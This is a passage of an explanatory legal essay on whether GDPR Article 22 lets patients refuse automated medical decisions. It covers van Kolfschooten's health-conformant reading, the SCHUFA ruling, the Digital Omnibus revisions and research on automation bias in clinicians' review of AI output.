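# Hannah van Kolfschooten on GDPR Article 22 and automated decisions in healthcare

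## Article 22 and the missing right to refuse automated medical decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data and has applied in every member state since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right, with certain exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes without human involvement when the consequences are serious. The standard example is software rejecting an online loan application. Hospitals and clinics are now starting to use similar software to sort patients by urgency, classify images of skin lesions and search records for people who qualify for a clinical trial. The GDPR's drafters did not write Article 22 with patients in mind, and its wording leaves unclear how far patients can rely on it.

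Hannah van Kolfschooten is a health lawyer who received her doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in March 2025 with the thesis *Patients' rights protection and artificial intelligence in the European Union* (2025). She now works at the University of Basel and belongs to a World Health Organization advisory group on AI in health. In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to…* (2024), an article for the Medical Law Review, she asks whether Article 22 lets patients refuse automated medical decisions. Her answer is a qualified yes. She finds no such right among the traditional rights of patients, but thinks Article 22 can supply part of the missing protection. She wants courts and authorities to interpret it in light of the special character of healthcare. The article was prompted by SCHUFA, a December 2023 ruling on credit scores in which the EU's Court of Justice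 interpreted Article 22 for the first time.

### The text and its purpose

Paragraph 1 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. To rely on this right, a patient therefore has to show that there was a decision, that it was based solely on automated processing, and that it had a legal or similarly significant effect on them.

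Paragraph 2 sets out three exceptions for controllers, the people or bodies that decide why and how to process personal data, such as hospitals. A controller may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if EU or national law authorises it, or if that person has given explicit consent. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. For contract and consent, paragraph 3 requires the controller to provide safeguards, which must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, adds specific information and an explanation of the decision to these safeguards. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves.

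Paragraph 4 matters most for hospitals because it restricts fully automated decisions based on health data, one of the "special categories" of personal data that Article 9 of the GDPR protects more strictly. A controller may make such decisions only if the person has explicitly consented or if a substantial public interest, grounded in law, requires the processing. Suitable safeguards must be in place either way. Suppose a private clinic lets software alone decide which patients get an urgent appointment, based on the symptoms they type in. The clinic might argue that its contract with the patient makes the automation necessary, which could satisfy paragraph 2. But because symptoms are health data, paragraph 4 would still require the patient's explicit consent or a law to rely on.

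Lawyers can read Article 22(1) as a right that a person has to claim or as a ban that binds the controller from the start. Van Kolfschooten treats it as a "default prohibition". The difference matters considerably for patients, who often do not know that software made a decision about them and so would not know to claim a right.

Before the GDPR, the 1995 Data Protection Directive already contained a similar right, along with a right to learn the logic behind automated processing. As van Kolfschooten recounts, the European Commission wanted people to keep some influence over decisions about them and to prevent human decision-makers from shifting their responsibility onto machines. Lawmakers also worried that automation would reduce people to objects and so offend human dignity. When the EU carried the rule over into the GDPR, it added concerns about technical faults and unfair discrimination.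 None of these reasons is specific to banking. Van Kolfschooten argues that patients' rights also derive from human dignity, and her proposal relies heavily on this shared basis.

### Health privacy and the gap in patients' rights

Van Kolfschooten uses "health privacy" as an umbrella term for what patients stand to lose, covering respect for their autonomy, protection of their medical data and physical integrity. All member states protect these in some form. Her examples show how automation can damage each of them. An AI insulin system that draws on a fitness tracker, phone location and hand-gesture sensing builds a detailed profile of the wearer's life, which companies could use to influence what the wearer buys. A skin cancer tool may perform worse for Black patients because its developers trained it on too few images of them, and the resulting errors harm them physically. A system that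 matches cancer drugs to a patient's molecular profile may weigh thousands of variables, so that neither doctor nor patient can follow the reasoning and the patient cannot make an informed choice.

Van Kolfschooten uses "privacy" broadly. She starts from a distinction that privacy scholars make between control over one's information, decisions and living space, then turns to patients' rights without matching them one to one with these categories. Bodily integrity, for example, is different from living space. The grouping still helps her argument because it presents bodily harm and loss of choice as matters that a data protection law might address, though whether the GDPR covers them has to be shown separately.

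Some bioethicists have proposed a right not to be subject to automated medical decision-making. As van Kolfschooten describes it, patients could in some circumstances refuse procedures that follow from automated decisions, as well as procedures where software only advised a doctor. Article 22 is much narrower because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Neither EU law nor the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, explicitly recognises the proposed right. She also argues that it cannot be derived from existing patients' rights. This second claim is more open to challenge, and it holds better for some rights than for others.

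Medical confidentiality controls who may learn about a patient's condition. Doctors may discuss a case with others on the treatment team without informing the patient, and van Kolfschooten thinks the same exception may apply when they share the information with an AI tool. Even if sending patient records to an outside company's product breaches confidentiality because the product is not a colleague, that only restricts where the data go, not how the hospital reaches its decision, so her conclusion about this right still holds.

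The right to physical integrity comes closer, because it protects patients against treatment they do not want. Van Kolfschooten accepts that patients can use it to refuse surgery by an autonomous robot or a partly automated diagnosis. This is hard to reconcile with her introduction, where she writes that national health laws give patients no direct legal means to refuse such procedures. The two statements are compatible only if an effective refusal involves more than saying no. In her view, physical integrity does not include a right to human intervention or a right to treatment without AI. If the hospital offers no alternative, a patient who refuses therefore goes without care.

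A right to refuse treatment also does not help someone who is denied treatment. In one of van Kolfschooten's examples, software could decide to deny a person emergency care because of their medical history. Article 22 applies to significant decisions whether they grant treatment or withhold it. This is probably the clearest case in which it would add to patients' existing rights.

The right to information is the least settled of the candidates. Health professionals must inform patients adequately about their care, but it is unclear whether they must disclose the use of AI at every step of the decision. Van Kolfschooten points out that if they do not have to, patients can neither approve nor refuse a system they do not know is being used. A national court could close this part of the gap by ruling that patients need to know about the use of AI, but patients would still have no claim to a different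 decision-maker.

Her analysis covers the core rights that member states share, not each country's statutes. Patients' rights are mainly a matter of national law, so a particular country may already offer more. With that reservation, her claim seems right, though "no right to refuse" overstates it. Patients can generally refuse, but they cannot insist on a human decision instead, and they have little protection against an automated refusal of care.

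Recent EU legislation does not give patients a general right to refuse automated medical decisions. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions in Article 86 but no right to refuse them. The European Health Data Space Regulation was still pending when van Kolfschooten wrote, and the EU adopted it in February 2025. It gives patients some control over how healthcare providers use their electronic health records, but no general right to refuse automated decisions.

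### Why the GDPR, and how to read it

Van Kolfschooten turns to the GDPR partly for practical reasons. Every member state has an independent data protection authority, and healthcare institutions have data protection officers, so patients can pursue a complaint without a lengthy lawsuit. The GDPR also applies across the EU, whereas patients' rights are spread across statutes, ethical codes and professional protocols that differ from country to country.

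Her other reason concerns design. The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, and she would extend this to patients' rights, which she calls "rights-by-design". An AI insulin system could record the grounds for each dose, such as food intake or activity, and let the wearer request more information about it. Patients would then have rights against the tool itself as well as against their doctor. The idea is attractive but modest, since a log of reasons helps only after the dose and somebody still has to answer the request.

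She concedes that the EU never intended the GDPR as a health law or designed it specifically around patients' rights. It has to coexist with much older national rules on medical confidentiality. She also admits that the practical benefit may be small. Most automated systems are opaque, so patients cannot always find out that a decision was automated or that it used their data, and objecting does not guarantee a different result. This weakens her point about data protection authorities, since people rarely complain about something they have not noticed. However, an authority can investigate on its own initiative, and if Article 22 is a ban by default, the authority need not wait for a patient to object.

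Because of these limits, she thinks relabelling Article 22 as a patients' right is not enough. In her introduction, she promises to outline a "health-conformant reading" in Section VI. The headings in the PubMed Central version skip from V to VII, and she defines the reading in the concluding remarks. She had also planned to draw her conclusions in Section VI, so the gap is most likely a numbering error.

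In those remarks, van Kolfschooten describes a reading of Article 22 that accounts for the particular features of healthcare and interprets it in light of the ethical values behind patients' rights in the member states. The reading introduces "conditional rights and safeguards", and she stresses that it is not a blanket ban on automated decisions in medicine. She hopes it will eventually lead to a special EU-wide right for patients.

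She gives little more detail than this, and does not list the conditions or say what "solely" or "human intervention" would mean for a judge who adopted the reading. EU courts already interpret legislation in conformity with fundamental rights where the wording allows it, and the name of her proposal echoes this practice. But her standard is looser, because ethical values are harder to define than the articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and member states may weigh them differently. Since she traces patients' rights back to the same human rights framework, a court could perhaps reach similar results through the Charter's provisions on dignity and the integrity of the person, without relying on ethical values.

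The wording of Article 22 leaves some room for such a reading. Paragraph 3 requires controllers to take "suitable measures", and the safeguards it names are only the minimum. A court or data protection authority could hold that, in a hospital, suitable measures include review by a clinician before treatment begins. A right to treatment without AI would be much harder to establish this way, because Article 22 regulates how controllers make decisions and does not oblige a hospital to run a second, non-automated service.

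### The Digital Omnibus

Any such reading depends on the wording of Article 22, which EU lawmakers are now revising. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the GDPR and several other digital laws. The Commission wanted to replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22. Without mentioning a right, its version says that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but only in the same three situations as before (contract, authorising law and explicit consent). The Commission also wanted to clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even when a human could have made the decision.

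The list of permitted cases would hardly have changed, but the provision would have started from what controllers may do. That is a poorer basis for Van Kolfschooten's argument, which depends on a right that belongs to the patient and that a court can interpret alongside other patient rights. The new wording on contracts would matter less in medicine, because the Commission kept the extra rule for health data, under which a hospital would still need explicit consent or a law based on a substantial public interest.

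Member states resisted the change of structure. In the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, the Presidency circulated a first draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February 2026. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the draft in March, noting in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone. The Presidency explained its second draft in an April note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Several governments had asked for a text that keeps both the prohibition, with its limited exemptions, and Article 22's character as a right, and the Presidency agreed. In recital 38, however, it adopted the Commission's point about contracts.

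In the Council of the EU's 21 May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), Article 22 again opens with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. The exceptions follow in the same paragraph, and the minimum safeguards and the health-data rule come later under new numbers. For patients, this is close to the present law.

After the May draft, the Presidency kept revising the package over the summer and autumn. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the member states' ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. In late October, the European Parliament did not have its own position. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can begin only once it does.

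The privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments by members of Parliament to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts for its *Ranking*, which compares how members treat privacy. The Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's negotiations paused after disputes inside the European People's Party, the largest group. In March the heads of state and government called for agreement on all pending simplification packages before the end of 2026, according to the June draft of the Council of the EU's mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). That deadline now looks very hard to meet. Until a new text takes effect, hospitals and patients have to work with the current Article 22.

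## When a medical decision counts as automated

Article 22 applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. A hospital therefore falls outside the article if it can show that any one of them is not met. "Solely" looks like the easiest to contest, because a doctor usually signs off on the software's output. In SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice rejected a comparable defence from a credit agency, but it is less clear how much of the ruling applies to hospitals.

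### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to predict things such as whether that person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden.

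The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether calculating the score is already a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The CJEU ruled that it is in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court gave the word a broad meaning. Recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure", and Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect people without changing their legal position. The result of a calculation can therefore be a decision. In a single paragraph, the Court found the "solely" requirement met because everyone agreed that scoring is profiling and the Wiesbaden court had described the scoring as automated in its question. On the effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the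 score is too low. Because the score plays a "determining role", calculating it is itself a decision that significantly affects the applicant.

The Court thus looked for human involvement in making the score rather than in refusing the loan. It considered the bank's staff only when assessing how strongly the bank relies on SCHUFA. If the same method applies in medicine, a doctor's signature at the end does not automatically take the software's output outside Article 22. However, the judgment sets no threshold for how strong the reliance must be. The terms "draws strongly" and "determining role" fit a bank that almost always follows the score, but it is unclear whether they cover a doctor who follows the software three times out of four.

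Advocate General Pikamäe (2023), in *Conclusions de l'avocat général*, had recommended this result nine months earlier. Advocates general give the Court independent opinions that do not bind it. For Pikamäe, a decision takes a position on a particular situation and is binding, unlike a recommendation. The legislature left the term undefined, so it can include acts with economic or social effects, but only if those effects are serious. Nothing in the file suggested that a human had assessed OQ individually when SCHUFA produced her score. The remaining question was whether the decision was SCHUFA's score or the bank's refusal. According to the Swiss legal website datenrecht.ch's summary of the opinion, the answer depends on whether the score in practice predetermines what the bank does. National courts have to establish this from the bank's internal rules and habits.

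Both the Advocate General and the Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, OQ could not ask SCHUFA for information about the logic behind her score, and the bank generally would not have it. In its critique of the opinion, datenrecht.ch denied that there was a gap, because a bank that owes applicants this information can contractually require the agency to supply it. It also warned that applicants could gain the ability to challenge the score but lose the chance to influence the refusal, which matters more to them.

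Hospitals differ from banks here because they typically choose the software, run it on their own patients and employ the doctors who read the results. Patients can therefore ask the same controller about both the software and the treatment. The CJEU tied its concern about a gap to cases in which "three stakeholders are involved", so this argument would help a patient's lawyer less in a hospital case. The broad meaning of "decision" and the test of reliance do not depend on it.

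The Court also described Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle" that applies even if nobody invokes it. This part of the ruling helps patients more clearly and supports van Kolfschooten's view of the article as a default prohibition.

### From lenders to hospitals

The Court did not rule on medical software, so applying its ruling to hospitals requires inference. Van Kolfschooten argues that the output of a fully automated medical system is equivalent to a decision, like the automatic refusal of an online loan. She extends this to software that only gives advice. For example, a system's advice on whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial can be a decision even though a health professional makes the final selection.

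She is more cautious about "solely". She thinks SCHUFA does not necessarily add anything on this condition, though she calls an equally broad interpretation "not unthinkable". The ruling may support her argument more than she claims, because the Court tested for automation at the stage where the score was made. A skin cancer label that software produces by itself would pass that test as easily as a credit score, and the remaining question would be how much the label influences the doctor.

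Van Kolfschooten distinguishes tools that act directly on the body, such as insulin systems, from tools that affect health indirectly through a diagnosis or a choice of treatment. She thinks both can affect patients significantly, but does not think medical decisions have legal effects. Meszaros, Minari and Huys (2022), in *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services*, count the denial of a social service as a legal effect and conclude that healthcare decisions meet Article 22's condition on effects. A significant effect is enough to meet that condition, so the disagreement makes little difference.

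Van Kolfschooten accepts that the effect of tools that only assist depends on how much weight the professional gives their advice. She attributes the Court's finding about banks to "empirical research", but the Court took it from the facts established by the Wiesbaden court. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. A patient would need similar evidence about a particular hospital or department, which is much harder to get than a lender's rules on minimum scores.

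SCHUFA also casts doubt on some earlier classifications. Meszaros and colleagues used the example of Covid-19 patients to distinguish profiling from decisions. In their example, software that predicts how severe the disease will become from a patient's diagnosis and health records is profiling. Software that decides alone whether the patient can leave hospital makes a solely automated decision. If it only supports the staff who decide, Article 22 does not apply. They wrote that profiling involves no decision and can only be a source for one. This is too simple after SCHUFA, because the prediction may itself be the decision if a ward nearly always follows it when choosing whether to send patients home.

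On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information issued a press release, *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), that extends the ruling to AI that analyses which patients are suitable for a study. The regulator argues that such results look like suggestions but resemble credit scores if they play a decisive role and rest on criteria that people can barely understand. This supports van Kolfschooten's trial example, although a press release is not a decision in a case. The regulator also gives more weight to opacity than the Court did. OQ could not see how SCHUFA had weighted her data, but the Court classified the score as a decision because of how banks used it. By that test, a simple and fully transparent points system could also fall under Article 22.

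Healthcare bodies have not always been sure whether Article 22 applies. According to *‘Leading by Science’ through Covid-19*, an article on automated decisions and Britain's NHS Data Store, the data protection impact assessment for the NHS Covid-19 app called it "arguable" that Article 22 applied. The assessment also identified legal powers that would support any automated decisions. This is a sensible precaution for a public body, but a private clinic may have no such powers.

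### Levels of automation

Van Kolfschooten sorts medical AI into three levels. One level is assisting systems, which make suggestions. Her main example is software that classifies an image of a skin lesion as benign or malignant. The health professional looks at both the image and the classification. Other assisting tools use a patient's records to recommend a breast cancer therapy.

Partially automated systems make the decision but request human input in some cases. In semi-automated diagnosis, the software classifies images and shows a professional only the borderline ones. Van Kolfschooten also includes software that searches patient data for people eligible for a clinical trial, and heart monitoring software that detects arrhythmias through a wearable or implanted device and alerts the cardiologist.

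In principle, fully automated systems decide without human involvement. Van Kolfschooten's examples are AI insulin delivery, precision medicine software that matches cancer patients with drugs, and surgical robots that locate a tumour, choose where to cut and sometimes operate by themselves.

Some of these examples could be classified differently. The trial software leaves the selection to a human and the heart monitor reports to a cardiologist, so both could count as assisting systems. They look automated mainly when they pass over a patient. The person choosing trial participants may never see a record that the search does not return, and the cardiologist may never see a heartbeat that triggers no alert. The drug-matching software could equally be advising an oncologist. The levels classify products, but Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals, and the same product can decide alone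 about one patient and only advise on another.

Article 22 can also apply to systems that don't use AI. In the older insulin systems that van Kolfschooten describes, patients enter what they ate and how much they exercised, and the pump automatically delivers the calculated dose. This is automated processing of personal data, so a hospital cannot avoid Article 22 by choosing simpler software.

Van Kolfschooten wrote in 2024 that full automation was "still not entirely possible". This was already too cautious for narrow tasks. Six months before her article, Pruski's *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* (2024) described ventilator software that automatically adjusts a patient's ventilation within limits, and the MIRUS device, which does the same for doses of inhaled sedatives. Pruski noted, however, that surgeons control the Da Vinci and Versius robots from a console, and expected autonomous operations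 to take some time yet.

A ventilator that adjusts its own settings within limits may fall outside Article 22, even though a clinician doesn't approve each change. A clinician has already decided to ventilate the patient, and a court could regard each adjustment as carrying out that decision. This argument weakens as the limits widen, because at some point the machine is deciding the treatment.

### A thousand skin lesions

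An invented example makes the conditions easier to apply to each patient. A clinic receives skin lesion images from 1,000 patients, one image each. Its software labels 800 as clearly benign, 50 as clearly malignant and 150 as borderline. The clinic could handle these labels in three ways. Under full review, a dermatologist sees every image with its label. Under borderline review, the dermatologist sees only the 150 borderline images. The other labels go into the records as diagnoses, and an assistant who has not seen the images books biopsies and sends discharge letters. Under automatic discharge, the software discharges the 800 patients labelled benign, and the dermatologist sees the remaining 200.

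| Does Article 22 apply? | Full review | Borderline review | Automatic discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clearly benign | Only if the label in practice settles the diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| 50 clearly malignant | Only if the label in practice settles the diagnosis | Arguable | Only if the label in practice settles the diagnosis |
| 150 borderline | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

Under full review, the software has produced every label automatically, so whether Article 22 applies depends on how strongly the dermatologist relies on them. Suppose the dermatologist agrees with 830 of the 850 clear labels. This resembles the banks that almost always refused a loan after a low score, but it is much weaker evidence of reliance, because two competent readers of an easy image will usually agree even if neither has seen the other's answer. To measure reliance, the clinic would have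 to compare how dermatologists diagnose the same images with and without the labels. If their diagnoses barely change, Article 22 should not apply, however high the rate of agreement.

Borderline review is different because nobody with medical training looks at the 800 benign images. The assistant carries out the result and has neither the competence nor the authority to change it, so software alone makes the decision that ends the patient's examination. Van Kolfschooten argues that even a correct all-clear affects a healthy person significantly, because further treatment decisions depend on correct and incorrect diagnoses alike. Besides, if four of the 800 patients do have melanoma, the clinic cannot know which four when it sends the letters. Significance therefore has to depend on the type of decision, or patients would have protection only after the harm had become visible.

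The decisions about the 50 patients with malignant labels are harder to classify. Software alone has sent them for an invasive biopsy, but the doctor who performs it can look at the lesion first and cancel the procedure. For the 150 borderline patients, the software gives no diagnosis, so the dermatologist has to make one.

Borderline review can produce more automated decisions (up to 850) than automatic discharge (800), although automatic discharge sounds like the most radical of the three arrangements because the software sends patients home by itself. Both are partially automated in van Kolfschooten's terms, so a court cannot infer from a system's level of automation how many of its patients Article 22 protects.

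### The case for a narrow reading

Most of the difficulty comes from the difference between how lenders and doctors make decisions. A low credit score is nearly enough to decide a loan application, sometimes because the lender's own rules leave staff no choice. A doctor can examine the patient, consider their history and order another test, and is professionally responsible for the result. The software's advice is one piece of evidence among several, and doctors differ in how they use it. Van Kolfschooten concedes that they do not necessarily "blindly follow" it. PHG Foundation's *A right to explanation* (2024), a guide to the GDPR for developers of medical software, also warns that not all machine learning for healthcare will trigger Article 22(1).

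Mourby and colleagues also expect solely automated decisions to be rare in healthcare, but for another reason. According to Pruski, their paper *Transparency of machine-learning in healthcare* (2021) argues that Article 22 sets a high bar for such systems. Patients would be entitled to meaningful information about how the system decides, which clinicians may be unable to give if the system is a black box. On this account, Article 22 discourages hospitals from automating fully, so it may matter a good deal even if courts seldom apply it. Meszaros and colleagues point out that hospitals can avoid the prohibition through meaningful human involvement. A hospital that keeps a doctor in the process for this reason gives its patients some of the protection Article 22 is meant to provide.

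The comparison with lenders is convincing for full review if doctors really weigh the advice. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer even when it is wrong, gives some reason to doubt that they do. The comparison does not help a clinic whose doctors never see the image, because the software's advice is then the only evidence in the decision. There may be few such products, but they can still affect many people. In the example, one clinic lets software decide about 800 patients in every 1,000.

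Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, thinks a law built around solely automated decisions is a poor fit for public authorities, which mostly use software to inform or steer officials. Her cases come from migration and asylum. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised higher-risk applicants more closely. When two organisations challenged the tool in court, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them, but withdrew it before the hearing. Palmiotto proposes asking how automation divides up the decision-making process, which fundamental rights are at stake and which sector-specific laws apply.

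Patient triage raises a similar problem, because software that puts someone at the back of the queue influences how soon a doctor will see them. A journal accepted Palmiotto's article a month before the SCHUFA ruling, which addresses part of her criticism. If a clinic books appointments strictly by urgency score, the score determines how long each patient waits, and a court could treat it as a decision even though a doctor later makes the diagnosis. But if the score is only one of the things a nurse considers, Article 22 probably does not apply, although the delay may be just as harmful.

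### What a health-conformant reading would change

Van Kolfschooten thinks courts will probably have to assess the health professional's involvement case by case. She does not say how her health-conformant reading would change the three conditions, so the consequences suggested here are inferences from that reading.

A court could treat any decision that ends or denies a medical examination as significant, whether or not the patient turned out to be ill, because physical integrity is one of the values behind patients' rights. It could also assess each patient's case separately. The clinic could not then defend 800 automatic discharges by pointing to the dermatologist's careful work on the other 200 images.

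The most useful change would be to require a hospital that denies making automated decisions to show what its doctors contribute. Patients cannot observe how their doctors use software, but a hospital can record how often doctors depart from the software's advice and why. A court sympathetic to van Kolfschooten could base this requirement on SCHUFA, where the CJEU recalled that controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR's basic principles, including lawfulness. This would go beyond the judgment, because in SCHUFA the national court's findings already included the evidence of reliance.

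Even a court that interpreted Article 22 broadly could not ignore the word "solely." If a dermatologist studies every image and overrules the software's label when the image does not support it, the dermatologist has made the decision. A patient who objects to any use of software would then have no claim under Article 22, although the right bioethicists have proposed could cover that case.

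## Human involvement as a legal test and as a safeguard

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, patients gain a right to human intervention only when no human was meaningfully involved before the decision. If a doctor genuinely reviews the case first, the decision is not based "solely" on automated processing and Article 22 does not apply. If the software decides alone, Article 22 applies, and where the hospital relies on a contract or on explicit consent, paragraph 3 lets the patient ask for a human to look at the result.

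### What counts as meaningful

The EDPB's criteria come from the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), which its predecessor wrote and the EDPB endorsed. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant data. A controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. If staff routinely apply a computer-generated profile and have no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

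A consultant dermatologist has both authority and competence even when a full waiting room leaves four seconds to review each image. Later guidance pays more attention to working conditions. The Dutch data protection authority, which consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention in 2025, warns that a reviewer under time pressure may contribute only a symbolic check. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, an article on patients' rights, considers whether clinicians have enough information and opportunity to understand an AI-mediated decision, to intervene and to reverse its consequences. It also cites an argument that oversight depends partly on "cognitive space", which clinicians in a busy clinic may well lack.

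A slightly odd consequence of the legal test is that the patients who most need the Article 22 safeguards are the least likely to hear of them. If a dermatologist at the skin clinic from the earlier example studies every image with care, patients get a real medical judgement but lose the safeguards, so a patient who doubts an all-clear has to rely on ordinary health law for a second look. If the dermatologist only clicks "confirm", patients keep the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision. However, a clinic that regards those clicks as a review will not tell patients that they have these rights.

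The health-conformant reading has a similar problem. A court could require a clinician's review before any irreversible treatment. If every patient then received a genuine review, the hospital's decisions would no longer be solely automated, and Article 22, the basis for the requirement, would no longer apply to them. Patients would lose nothing as long as the reviews remained genuine, but someone would have to keep checking them.

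If evidence shows that doctors mostly follow the software, then on van Kolfschooten's argument Article 22 covers more medical decisions than hospitals acknowledge. But the person a patient can then ask to intervene may be just as inclined to follow the software.

### The case for a human

Van Kolfschooten argues that patients might benefit from human intervention because a health professional can counter the reduction of patients to numbers and bring moral values, empathy and compassion into the process. She cites research linking these to health outcomes. Another reason she gives is that trust in the professional influences whether people seek care.

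Professionals can also check the result against the individual patient. Van Kolfschooten's example is cardiac arrest, where symptoms differ between men and women. A doctor could notice that the software has missed a woman's symptoms. Finally, doctors have duties of confidentiality and informed consent, which apply in addition to the GDPR.

A doctor has to talk to the patient to show empathy and meet professional duties, and one who always agrees with the software can still do that well. But to check for errors, the doctor has to be able to tell when the software is wrong and be willing to overrule it. Most of van Kolfschooten's doubts are about error checking.

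### Can doctors tell when the software is wrong?

Van Kolfschooten doubts that human involvement is an effective safeguard, partly because many systems are opaque. Hospitals use them for their "inhuman efficiency", a phrase she takes from the legal scholar Sarra, and this efficiency makes it hard for a human to work out what went wrong in a particular case and justify a different answer. Her main empirical support is a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*.

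In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, one of which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Predictions from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With highlighted X-rays the loss was 9.1 points, but the difference between the two losses could easily be due to chance.

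The biases were probably cruder than those a hospital would meet, which makes it more worrying that clinicians missed them. But clinicians reading vignettes cannot examine the patient or order another test, and no one is harmed if they are wrong. The result is strong evidence against one kind of explanation as a remedy, but weaker evidence about care on a ward.

Van Kolfschooten's other main doubt concerns automation bias. She cites an older study in which readers of mammograms failed to act on abnormalities that the computer had missed, and felt reassured when it flagged nothing on an ambiguous image. In a newer experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists at three levels of experience rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions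 were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Van Kolfschooten reports that all the radiologists were prone to automation bias "irrespective of experience level". This is true, but it leaves out how much experience helped. The very experienced radiologists resisted a wrong suggestion more than twice as often as the beginners, so the reviewer's experience matters a great deal to a patient who asks for human intervention.

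She also mentions "selective adherence", the tendency to follow an algorithm mainly when its prediction fits a stereotype. A reviewer with this tendency might correct some of the software's random errors but accept its discriminatory ones. Human review would then be least useful against one of the harms that led lawmakers to extend the rule.

### Agreement and dependence

The cases where the software is wrong show whether a doctor depends on it. A high rate of agreement with the software does not prove dependence, as the skin clinic example showed.

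Suppose software classifies 1,000 skin lesions as benign or malignant and gets 960 right. A dermatologist who forms an independent view accepts 940 of the 960 correct labels and overrules 30 of the 40 wrong ones. A colleague who depends on the software accepts 958 of the correct labels and overrules only two of the wrong ones. The first agrees with the software 95.0% of the time and the second 99.6%, so an audit of agreement would show that both mostly accept its labels. It would not show that the first overrules 75% of the software's errors and the second only 5%.

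A hospital that wants to defend its review as meaningful should therefore measure how often its doctors catch wrong labels. This takes some effort, because nobody knows at the time which labels are wrong, and patients with a benign label often don't get the biopsy that would reveal a mistake. The hospital could mix archived images with confirmed diagnoses but false labels into its doctors' regular work, and count how many of the false labels they catch. A data protection authority could understand the result without knowing how the software works.

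A human check can make results worse. In the same example, the independent dermatologist corrects 30 wrong labels but wrongly overrules 20 correct ones, which leaves 970 correct diagnoses, ten more than the software alone. A less skilled doctor who corrected the same 30 but overruled 50 correct labels would end up with 940, 20 fewer than the software alone. More accurate software leaves a reviewer fewer errors to correct and more correct labels to overrule by mistake.

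In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, an analysis of 106 experiments from many fields, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This tended to happen when the AI was better than the people. When the people were better, the combination tended to outperform both. In medicine, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4, which newer models have long overtaken, scored 76%, and those with conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 points higher than the conventional group. The trial is only indirect evidence about human review, because the physicians used the model as they liked and were not reviewing a finished diagnosis.

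A right to human intervention can be justified even if human involvement makes results worse on average. Individual patients invoke it when they have a reason to object, perhaps because the software ignored something in their history, and such patients are not a random sample. But this argument supports review on request far better than compulsory review of every case.

### Training, skill and liability

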